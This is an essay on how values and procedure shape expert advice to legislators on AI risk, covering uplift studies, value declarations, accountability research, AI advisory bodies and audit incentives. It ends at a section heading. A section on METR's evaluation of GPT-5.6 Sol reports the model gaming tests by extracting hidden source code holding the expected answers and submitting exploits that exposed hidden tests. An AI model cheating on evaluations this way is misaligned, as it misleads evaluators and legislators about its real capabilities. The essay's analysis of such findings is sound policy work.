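Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argued in 2000 that scientists face inductive risk long before they can report a probability, because mistakes in choosing methods, sorting data or interpreting results can hurt people. In one of her examples, groups of pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Misjudging a borderline slide could lead to needless regulation or leave a cause of cancer undetected.

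Evaluators who study uplift would face borderline cases too. In a hypothetical study, 100 novices plan a task with a search engine, and another 100 also have an AI model. If graders pass only plans that would clearly work, 20 novices succeed without the model and 24 succeed with it, an uplift of 4 percentage points. If they also pass borderline plans, the numbers rise to 30 and 42, an uplift of 12 points. Graders who most fear missing a danger have a reason to pass the borderline plans, while those who most fear needless rules have a reason to fail them. Setting the grading standard before seeing any results prevents graders from adjusting it to get the answer they want, but someone still has to decide how strict it should be.

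A cut-off for statistical significance has a similar effect. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap of 12 points or more in either direction about 8% of the time. An evaluator who used the common 5% cut-off would report no significant uplift, while one who used a 10% cut-off would report that the model helped.

Katie Steele, another philosopher, added in 2012 that advisers must translate what they believe into terms that policymakers can use. The climate panel has a standard scale on which "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10% and "unlikely" means at most 33%. If an adviser's evidence points to a probability between 3% and 12%, neither term fits well. "Very unlikely" might make readers too relaxed and "unlikely" might alarm them too much, so the adviser has to consider which mistake would be worse.

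Jeffrey and Betz have a good reply to each of these examples taken alone. The evaluators can publish both ways of grading, the size of the gap and the uncertainty around it. The adviser can give the range of 3% to 12% and ignore the verbal scale. The reply weakens as the choices add up. A study with ten decisions, each with two defensible options, has 1,024 possible versions, and no legislator will read them all. The evaluators could sensibly report only the decisions that change the result much, but they would then have to judge how much change matters to a legislature.

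Douglas later argued that scientists may use their values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not in place of evidence. On this view, Ana may ask for less evidence than Ben before she recommends a test, but she must not raise the probability she reports because the danger frightens her.

Without this limit, a legislature might allow for the same fear twice. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.5%, but an adviser reports 5% to be on the safe side. A legislator who thinks a missed danger is 49 times as bad as a needless rule would support the rule if the probability were above 2%. She would vote for it at the reported 5%, believing she had applied her own weights, although she would have voted against it at 0.5%.

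Elliott argues in *The dangerous myth of value-free science* that trying to keep science free of values makes scientists less trustworthy, because values unavoidably affect how they interpret evidence and choose between models. If scientists hide those values, nobody can examine them. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, allows in *Scientific American* that neutrality may be worth aiming for in research even if nobody fully achieves it, but she thinks it may be counterproductive in public communication, since people tend to trust messengers who share their values.

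### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

A June 2026 measurement shows how much can depend on one decision about data. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

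| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while the highest amounts to nearly seven working weeks.

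If a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure could understate its abilities, because it might have solved the task without cheating. Counting the attempt as a success could overstate them, because an exploit that works in a test may be useless in ordinary work. Leaving such attempts out avoids this choice, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

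Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Under METR's standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt even at the top of the confidence interval. Under either of the other methods, its estimated time horizon would exceed the limit. If the law didn't say how to count cheating, the legislature would be leaving that decision to the evaluator.

People may prefer a method because of what they want to find out, as well as which error they fear. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's job has good reason to count cheating as failure, while someone worried about break-ins might be more interested in the cheating than in the tasks. Nothing suggests that METR chose its standard method to make this model look weaker.

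METR did what Betz would recommend when it published all three figures and explained why they differ. But it also concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It did not believe the model would enable fully automated AI research, and gave no probability for this. Rudner would have asked how sure METR needed to be before saying so, and how bad it would be if METR were wrong.

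### Which harms to assess

Evaluators also make a value judgment when they decide what to test for. A harm that nobody assesses adds nothing to L in the threshold formula. Even a perfect measurement of biological uplift doesn't show whether a model wrongly rejects job applicants.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines American plans to license independent bodies that would check AI systems. It finds that most of these plans cover catastrophic risks and the models themselves much more than everyday harms or how people use the systems. An Illinois law, for example, will require large frontier developers to have their catastrophic-risk assessments independently audited every year from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to test systems where people use them, since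 the same model may need independent checks when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

These advisers belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation, and a wider remit could bring such organisations more business. However, their proposed rule takes some power away from evaluators. They say legislators should set the criteria for which systems need independent checks, such as how severe and reversible the harm is and how many people it could affect. Evaluators should then apply those criteria, not decide for themselves which risks call for regulation.

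That division of labour is sensible when the legislature has set the criteria. Often it has not, so the evaluator has to choose them and should at least list what it left out. Kalkar and colleagues want every verification record to name what the evaluators excluded and explain how this limits the conclusion. "We found no dangerous biological uplift" is a much narrower claim than "the model is safe", and a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

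Even a definition can direct attention towards some harms. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the UN panel's description of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks the panel was trying to be neutral but made a political choice, because its wording leaves out the people who design and train the systems. The definition the OECD adopted in 2019, by contrast, mentioned "human-defined objectives".

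Salvaggio is right that the panel could have worded the definition differently, but it is less clear that the wording misled anybody. He acknowledges that the panel also wrote that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm, so the definition did not stop it from pointing to the people responsible. His prediction that the wording will shape policy for years may prove true, but he could not yet test it two weeks after the report came out.

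### Whether declaring values costs credibility

Many scientists keep quiet about their values because they expect to lose credibility if they declare them. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?* (2025), which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear that advocacy might damage scientists' standing with the public from the fear that it might make other scientists doubt their objectivity. Experiments have mostly tested the public's reaction.

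*Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports two online experiments with US adults about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics whose health effects scientists dispute. Participants saw a slide from a talk by an invented scientist, Dr Riley Spence. Spence prioritised economic growth on some slides, prioritised public health on others, and mentioned no values on the rest. In the first experiment, with 494 participants, Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it does not. In the second, with 482, Spence recommended either stronger or weaker regulation.

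Participants then rated their trust in Spence on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, trust was 0.89 points lower when Spence declared economic growth values than when Spence declared none, and 0.46 points lower for public health values. In the second, trust was 1.05 points lower for economic growth values and 0.27 points lower for public health values, though the 0.27-point difference was small enough to be due to chance. Elliott and colleagues found no group that trusted Spence more after a declaration, not even people who shared Spence's values.

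The first experiment is also relevant to stealth advocacy. Among participants who shared Spence's values, declaring those values reduced trust in Spence if the conclusion fitted them, but not if it went against them. So if an adviser who values public health reports that a chemical is harmless, declaring that value may not reduce trust among people who share it. But some of these subgroups had fewer than 100 people, and Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory.

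When another research team repeated the first experiment in 2021 with 988 US adults, the penalty mostly disappeared. Participants rated a scientist who declared values only 0.12 points lower on a seven-point scale of trustworthiness (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.04). The choice of value made more difference, as the scientist who valued public health scored about 0.65 points higher than the one who valued economic growth. The team found no clear sign that participants favoured scientists who shared their own values.

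The repeat used a larger sample and a different recruitment service and rating scale. The pandemic may also have accustomed people to hearing scientists talk about protecting public health. The larger study is better evidence about the average effect, though it can't rule out a small penalty. In both studies, the scientist's conclusion mattered more than the declaration. Participants in the repeat rated Spence about a point higher for finding that BPA was harmful than for finding that it was not.

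Cologna and colleagues tested Hempel's distinction in Switzerland. In their first study, 367 people read a tweet by an invented climate scientist. One version said that higher carbon taxes are an effective way to limit climate change. The other said that the agreed international goals were too weak and urged the government to raise the taxes. On a six-point scale, the scientist's average trustworthiness was 4.35 for the first version and 4.22 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although readers thought the scientist who challenged the goals was slightly less objective. A second study with 819 people again found no overall difference in trustworthiness. In both studies, people's prior support for the policy strongly predicted how much they trusted the scientist.

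These results give advisers only limited reassurance. Every tweet recommended or favoured a policy, so the studies do not compare a scientist who takes a position with one who takes none. Cologna and colleagues add that stronger climate action was popular in Switzerland, and that participants may not have noticed the difference between the messages.

The effect of advocacy on a scientist's credibility seems to depend on what the scientist advocates. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper article on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change, written by an invented scientist. The article gave information alone or with either a mild or a controversial proposal. On an eight-point scale, calling for compulsory yearly flu shots lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 points compared with information alone. Mild proposals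 raised it by 0.28 points for severe weather and 0.29 for climate change. The controversial proposal on severe weather also raised it, by 0.26 points.

*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Pielke's roles in a Dutch experiment with 996 people. Participants read a text about replacing garden tiles with plants, written by either a science arbiter or an issue advocate. They rated the advocate slightly more credible overall, with averages between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in every version. However, people who worried little about climate change tended to find the advocate less credible than the arbiter. The advocate had also removed the tiles from his own garden, so readers may have found him more credible because he followed his own advice. Garden tiles are also much less divisive than AI regulation.

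Beall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that suggests a reason for the mixed results. People who had been led to expect climate scientists to persuade trusted a persuasive message more than people who expected them only to inform. An adviser whom a legislature appoints as a neutral expert might therefore lose more trust by advocating than an open campaigner would.

The study closest to AI is *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (2025), in which American adults read a medical scientist's account of why he or she was developing diagnostic AI. Readers who saw the scientist as benevolent were more absorbed in the account and identified more with the scientist. The study recommends that scientists share altruistic motives rather than credentials or ambitions. But a legislator who hears a scientist's good motives still learns little about which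 errors the scientist is willing to risk. Ana and Ben could both sincerely say that they want to protect the public.

American survey data suggest that withholding values does not remove suspicion either. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (2024) reports that 84% of adults were very or somewhat confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information about their field. Yet 70% thought scientists would probably not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study. Many also doubted that scientists share their values.

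None of these experiments tested legislators, and none measured whether a declaration helped people use the advice better. Dr Spence's declarations named a national priority but did not include how much health Spence would give up for growth or how this affected Spence's reading of the evidence. They could lower participants' opinion of Spence without helping them find a mistake. As Elliott and colleagues argue, scientists may also have an ethical duty to be open about their values, even if it makes them somewhat less credible.

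### What a usable declaration contains

A legislator needs enough detail to work out what the advice would be under other values. Ana's declaration for the testing recommendation might contain the following:

| Item | Ana's declaration (invented) |
|---|---|
| Errors feared | Missing a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or delaying a harmless model by several weeks |
| Relative weights | The missed danger is about 99 times as bad, and anything from 30 to 300 times seems defensible |
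| Whose losses count | Everyone who might be infected, in any country, as well as patients who would benefit from the model and the developer's customers and owners |
| How other weights change the advice | At a probability of 5%, testing is worthwhile if the missed danger is more than 19 times as bad as a needless rule |

The last row is the most useful because a legislator who rejects Ana's weights can still use it. The figure of 19 comes from the threshold formula. At a probability p, the advice changes when L/C equals (1 − p)/p, which at 5% is 0.95/0.05. A legislator doesn't have to decide whether the true ratio is 40 or 400, since both lead to the same vote. Only people whose ratio is near 19 need to think harder about it.

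Ana should do the same for the decisions inside the finding. Suppose she put the probability at 5% because the graders passed borderline plans, and would have put it at 2% if they had been strict. At 2%, the figure in the last row would be 49 instead of 19. She considers anything from 30 to 300 defensible, and part of that range is below 49, so her advice depends on how the graders treated those plans. A legislator should hear about that decision before the vote.

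Whose losses count can be just as important. Suppose Ana's weight of 99 includes deaths worldwide, while the cost of a needless test falls entirely on her own country, which has a twentieth of the world's population. If the harm would be spread evenly and a legislator there counts only deaths at home, the full harm drops from 100C to 5C. Subtracting the cost of the rule leaves an L of 4C. This legislator has Ben's threshold of 20% and should vote against testing at 5%, although she agrees with Ana about how bad each death would be.

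Advisers who say they can't put a number on such things can give a range instead, since a single number like 99 looks more exact than any real judgment about a pandemic. Those who can't give even a range can answer simpler questions, such as whether their advice would be the same if the tests delayed every model by a year. An adviser who can't say what would change the advice hasn't shown that it follows from the evidence.

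Advisers could also use the public's values in place of their own. Cologna and colleagues cite the philosopher Andrew Schroeder, who argued in 2019 that scientists who must appeal to values should appeal to those held by the public or its representatives. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86% of Americans wanted compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if AI development slowed. The poll shows which way most people lean but not how much delay they would accept, so an adviser could not derive a value of L/C from it.

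Advisers could also choose their declared weights to fit a recommendation they had already decided to make. Disclosing financial interests would not reveal this, because the adviser may have none. A legislator can test the declaration by applying its weights to another proposal. If Ana thinks a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a needless rule, she should also support DNA screening that would cost the same and has a 2% chance of preventing an equally bad attack. If she opposes it, she has either left out a reason or declared weights she does not use.

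## Whether to judge advisers by results or by procedure

A declaration of values shows how an adviser weighs one error against another, but not whether the adviser judges the facts well. A legislator who can't check the facts could look at how the adviser's earlier judgments turned out, or at how the adviser reached the current one. Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, where people answer for how a judgment turned out, from process accountability, where they must justify how they reached it.

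### The case for results

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that doctorates, long experience and access to classified information made almost no difference to their accuracy, and that the experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than the others. Tetlock discovered this by asking for probabilities and later comparing them with what happened, so a committee that chose advisers by their CVs would have missed it.

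Advisers can also follow good procedure and still be wrong. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers argued in 2011 that American intelligence agencies judged analysts mostly by whether they followed approved methods, but had hardly tested whether those methods made estimates more accurate.

An evaluator could have the same problem. Suppose it publishes its methods in advance and has two outside biologists review every uplift study, but its harmless stand-in tasks have little to do with making a pathogen. Each study will follow the rules but may be wrong in the same direction as the others, and reviewers who accept the stand-ins won't notice. To find the error, somebody would have to compare the studies with evidence from outside the procedure, such as what novices manage to do in a laboratory.

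### The case for procedure

Results usually arrive too late to inform the decision. The hypothetical forecast that uplift will grow covers two years, but the legislature may have to vote this spring. By the time anyone can score the forecast, the adviser may have changed jobs and the models may no longer be in use.

Luck is a bigger problem when the dangers are rare. Suppose an adviser assures a legislature on ten occasions that a model poses no danger, when the true chance of danger is 5% each time. If the cases are independent, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that nothing goes wrong. This careless adviser will probably have a perfect record, while a colleague who correctly put the chance at 5% each time will seem to have raised ten false alarms.

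People find it hard to ignore luck even when they have all the relevant facts. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision as worse if the patient died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

Advisers who expect this treatment will give the legislature advice that protects their own careers. By his declared weights, Ben, the invented adviser from the previous section, should favour testing only if the probability of danger is above 20%. But a missed attack might end his career, while a needless delay would bring him a few complaints. If he minds the missed attack 500 times as much as the delay, his private threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%, and he would recommend tests for almost anything. An adviser whose superiors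 punish delay would be biased against testing.

Judging advisers by procedure avoids some of these problems because a reviewer can examine the procedure before anyone knows the result. But advisers can then protect themselves by following every step of a standard method that they suspect doesn't fit the problem.

### What experiments have found

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability in 1999 and found that it often failed to improve thinking. People who knew their audience's views tended to move towards them, and people who had already committed to a position tended to defend it. Accountability was most likely to make people self-critical if they learned of it before forming an opinion. It also helped if they didn't know the audience's views, and if they thought the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask and cared more about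 the process than about a particular outcome.

Legislative hearings meet few of these conditions. Committee members have often announced their views, and they question advisers after the report is finished. A committee could at least fix the second problem by telling advisers, when it commissions the report, which choices they will have to explain.

Some early experiments favoured process accountability. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) had business students choose which of two beers should get extra marketing money. The students then learned that the chosen beer was doing badly and divided a further sum between the two. Those who expected to be judged on their method put less into the failing beer than those who expected to be judged on results. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) found that process accountability improved some aspects of people's probability judgments, while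 outcome accountability mostly made them noisier.

The advantage of process accountability depends on the task. In three experiments, Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) had people learn to predict a quantity from several clues. Process accountability helped when each clue added to the total independently, but the benefit disappeared when the clues interacted. Dangers from AI may well interact. A model's knowledge of biology and its ability to operate laboratory software could be dangerous together even if each is fairly harmless alone, and an evaluator who carefully scores them one at a time could miss the danger.

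The best evidence for outcome accountability comes from a larger and longer experiment. Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, reported in 2017 on a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to one of four conditions:

| Condition | What forecasters had to answer for |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Process | How well their reasoning followed guidelines for good forecasting |
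| Outcome | How accurate their forecasts were |
| Hybrid | Both |

Forecasters who were held accountable did better than those in the control group. Accountability for results improved accuracy more than accountability for procedure did, and the gap grew over the ten months. But forecasters accountable for procedure shared their knowledge more effectively, which made people who saw their work more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for procedure, and better at sharing knowledge than those accountable only for results.

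This result differs from the earlier ones probably because the forecasters had months of feedback to learn from. A student told in a single laboratory session that only results matter feels more pressure but gets no help improving. Most advice to legislatures is like the laboratory session, since an adviser may write about a subject such as biological testing only once.

The tournament was also very unlike politics, because its questions had clear answers within months and no minister would blame the forecasters for a disaster. They made forecasts rather than recommendations, so the experiment can't show how to judge an adviser who urges a legislature to require tests. Still, legislators, much like the people who read other forecasters' explanations, need advice they can use as well as advisers who are often right. That favours asking advisers for their reasoning even where results are available.

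Process accountability also carries a risk here, because it can push people to conform to a standard practice that is wrong. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) described this risk and the opposite one, that outcome accountability can push people to abandon a standard practice that is right.

Together, the experiments support judging an adviser by results when the adviser has made many forecasts whose outcomes will soon be known. For a single recommendation about a rare danger, the legislator has to rely mainly on procedure.

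### What a procedural test checks

In 2003, David Cash and colleagues proposed three criteria based on their study of how science informs decisions about the environment and development. Advice is credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate, and relevant (they wrote "salient") if it meets decision-makers' needs. It is legitimate if the people it affects can see that its producers were unbiased and treated opposing views and interests fairly. *The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions* (Allegra, 2026) applies these criteria to Europe, where food scares showed what happens when advice doesn't meet them.

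Until the 1990s, the same European institutions assessed food risks and decided what to do about them. Small groups of scientists with ties to industry gave the advice, and officials presented their policies as following from science alone. Public confidence collapsed after the BSE ("mad cow") crisis. The EU then created the European Food Safety Authority to assess risks and left the decisions to the Commission.

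Allegra notes two difficulties with this reform. Officials stressed the new body's independence without making clear whether they meant independence from industry or from politicians. They also relied more on committees of university scientists than on specialists in regulation, because they hoped the "best scientists" would win back the public. Choosing advisers who are stronger on one criterion can therefore mean they are weaker on another. For example, an excellent laboratory researcher may know little about what a regulator can enforce.

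Official codes turn these criteria into duties. Under the British government's code of practice for scientific advisory committees, chairs should make sure that every member is heard, and committees should not hide real differences to reach unanimity. Committees should normally publish their advice and keep a record of how they reached it. The government added further principles in 2010, after the Home Secretary had dismissed David Nutt, the chair of its drugs advisory council, for publicly criticising drug policy. These principles protect advisers' freedom to publish their research and commit ministers to explaining publicly why they reject advice.

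The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and to have safeguards against undue influence from special interests and from whoever appoints the members. The law doesn't specify how to measure balance, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the balance requirement. It also doesn't cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, so it doesn't protect the evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

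The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the most developed rules for stating uncertainty. It expresses confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how consistent it is. When it can estimate a probability, it uses the likelihood scale described earlier, which runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%) to "virtually certain" (at least 99%). An evaluator using this system might report with medium confidence that a model gives novices some uplift, because the studies are few but mostly agree. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the panel intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

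According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), the climate panel's authors meet repeatedly to argue instead of voting. If they can't agree, they may describe the competing interpretations and attach dissenting comments. Outsiders review each report in several rounds.

A legislator can reduce all this to six checks, applied here to the testing recommendation.

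| Check | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Question asked | Did someone ask whether tests would reduce the danger, or only how to run them? |
| Choice of experts | Who chose the biologists, and did anyone who doubts the danger take part? |
| Peer review | Did outsiders examine the uplift study, and can others read their objections? |
| Recorded dissent | How many members disagreed, about what, and why? |
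| Stated uncertainty | How likely is it that uplift will grow, and by how much? |
| Freedom to publish | Could the advisers have published a finding that the government disliked? |

A dissent is useful only if it reaches the person making the decision. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons. The State Department's analysts wrote in it that the evidence for a revived nuclear programme was inadequate, and they turned out to be right. The public version left out most of the dissent, so anyone who read only that version saw more agreement than there was.

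### The International AI Safety Report

Governments can advise Yoshua Bengio on the content of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, which he chairs, but they don't control it. The report lists the advisory panel as of July 2025, with seats for 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Many panel members were officials, including a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, but Bengio has editorial control, so none could delete a passage that embarrassed a government.

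Governments have more power over the IPCC's work than over the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, because they approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. This commits them to the text, but it is slow and lets any government try to weaken a sentence. The AI report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, is faster to produce and better protected from diplomats, but its readers depend heavily on Bengio to treat dissent fairly.

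The report is also unusual in that its sources don't have to be peer-reviewed, as Bommasani explains. The writers select sources for originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. Requiring peer review would exclude much of what is known about recent models, which is a good reason to allow other sources. But this approach relies on the writers instead of outside reviewers to check quality, so a legislator who relies on one important claim should look up what kind of source supports it.

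Bommasani calls the report the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy but thinks it should not also be a means of creating consensus, because writing it already takes more than a hundred people many months. A legislator can use the report to see where experts already agree, but writing it doesn't take those experts through the rounds of argument that might lead them to agree on more.

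### The UN panel's missing rules

The UN's scientific panel began work without settled rules of procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) reports that the founding resolution did not specify who would set them. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on matters such as conflicts of interest, decision-making and the approval of reports. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and passed a vague resolution instead.

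Part of the disagreement was about independence. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so his account comes from one side of the dispute.

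The richer countries had a reasonable case. A plenary that writes the rules can also use them to block unwelcome conclusions, and the IPCC's approval sessions have become harder as climate policy has grown more political. Each IPCC reporting cycle takes six to seven years, while the AI panel must report every year. The AI panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report about four months later.

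However, the panel can explain its own methods without governments. In July, Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel had not explained how it decides what to write when members disagree, although its mandate includes documenting disagreement. The report states only that "no member endorses every point". It doesn't identify which points each of the 40 members declined to endorse, so readers can't distinguish a claim that 39 members accept from one that 21 accept.

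A general caveat like this helps a large, varied group sign one document. It may also protect members whose governments or employers would dislike a particular dissent. The panel could keep that protection and still publish how many members objected to each main finding and why, without naming them. A legislator considering the testing recommendation would read a finding of biological uplift quite differently if 18 members had objected to it than if 2 had.

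Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, summaries of its meetings and its responses to expert feedback. They are also concerned about its independence from the UN, since its secretariat sits in the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policies to promote. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, member states had not wanted to put the secretariat there and had wanted to draw on staff from across the UN. Tucker and colleagues propose a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work, and pooled funding so that no country's donation pays for a particular report.

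### CAISSI's halt to publication

The White House restricted the public work of CAISSI, then called CAISI, in June 2026. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, describes the decision, citing unnamed people familiar with it. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order. The centre continued to test models internally.

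The order, signed on 2 June, required the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. It also let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The case for the halt is that some findings would help attackers, and that the government needed to decide what to classify before releasing more. Senator Ted Budd (2026) accepted that foreign states might steal or sabotage American technology, but asked the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on it.

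The Associated Press's later report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad. NIST, the centre's parent institute, lists several items from after the June order, including guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it finished testing on 8 July. Later that month, CAISI and the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model.

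The Kimi K3 assessment states its uncertainty well. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The evaluators warned that the simulated network had no active defenders. They also said their overall estimate of the model's cyber ability was less precise than their estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

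The centre published useful results about a dangerous capability without printing a working attack, which weakens the security argument for a complete halt. The argument is stronger for American models, because developers lend them to the centre voluntarily, often before release and with safeguards removed, and might stop if the centre published the weaknesses it found.

The missing information is mostly about those American models. CAISI said in a May announcement, which the White House later had removed, that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. The NIST list contains only a handful of model assessments, and those since 2025 concern Chinese models, with American ones included mainly for comparison. The June halt therefore worsened an existing shortage of published information about American models.

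Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that even the reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. In his AI plan, the President had told the centre to study those subjects and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna also asked the Commerce Secretary for the specific justification for blocking the reports.

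For the testing recommendation, a legislature would most want to know how much biological uplift the leading American models give. The classified process that the June order gives the security agencies covers cyber capabilities, so it would not answer that question. CAISSI could answer it, because its mission covers biological risks, but it may not be free to publish the answer.

### The reported line to the White House

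In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The AP's sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre, so the arrangement is plausible but unconfirmed.

Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The centre's recent history gives them some grounds. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

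Supporters of a closer link answer that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre lacked influence before. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even though it seems to have tested the model days earlier. No one in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to it.

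Evaluators can also be close to a head of government and still do useful public work. Transformer notes that Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Yet developers' reports on their recent models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that its American counterpart found. A legislator should therefore pay less attention to whom the evaluators meet than to who can change or withhold what they write. An informal connection makes that harder to establish, because no document assigns the power to anyone.

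The administration has also kept related procedures private. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported in August that the government had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but had not published it. Five senators asked for an unclassified explanation of how the government restricts access to models, with a classified annex if necessary, and for a framework set out in law. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House cyber office declined in November to release key documents about the testing framework, after reaching an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

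The senators' suggestion of a classified annex would address much of the security concern. Congress could require CAISSI to send the relevant committees every completed assessment, along with any changes requested by officials outside the centre. The centre could publish the results once the developer had fixed the weaknesses. If it never publishes them, outsiders can't judge it by results either, because they will have no record of this year's uplift to compare with a test of next year's models.

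## What studies show about payment, disclosure and access

CAISI publishes little about American models, so legislators get much of what they know about them from private evaluators. These evaluators need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and developers pay for some of the tests. An expert who depends on the company under examination may soften a finding without lying outright. Researchers have measured how much this happens and what reduces it, though mostly in fields other than AI.

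### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

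The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which covered the cost of a proper audit and a modest profit.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks.

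Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

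The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator could shut them down.

### Which part of the package worked

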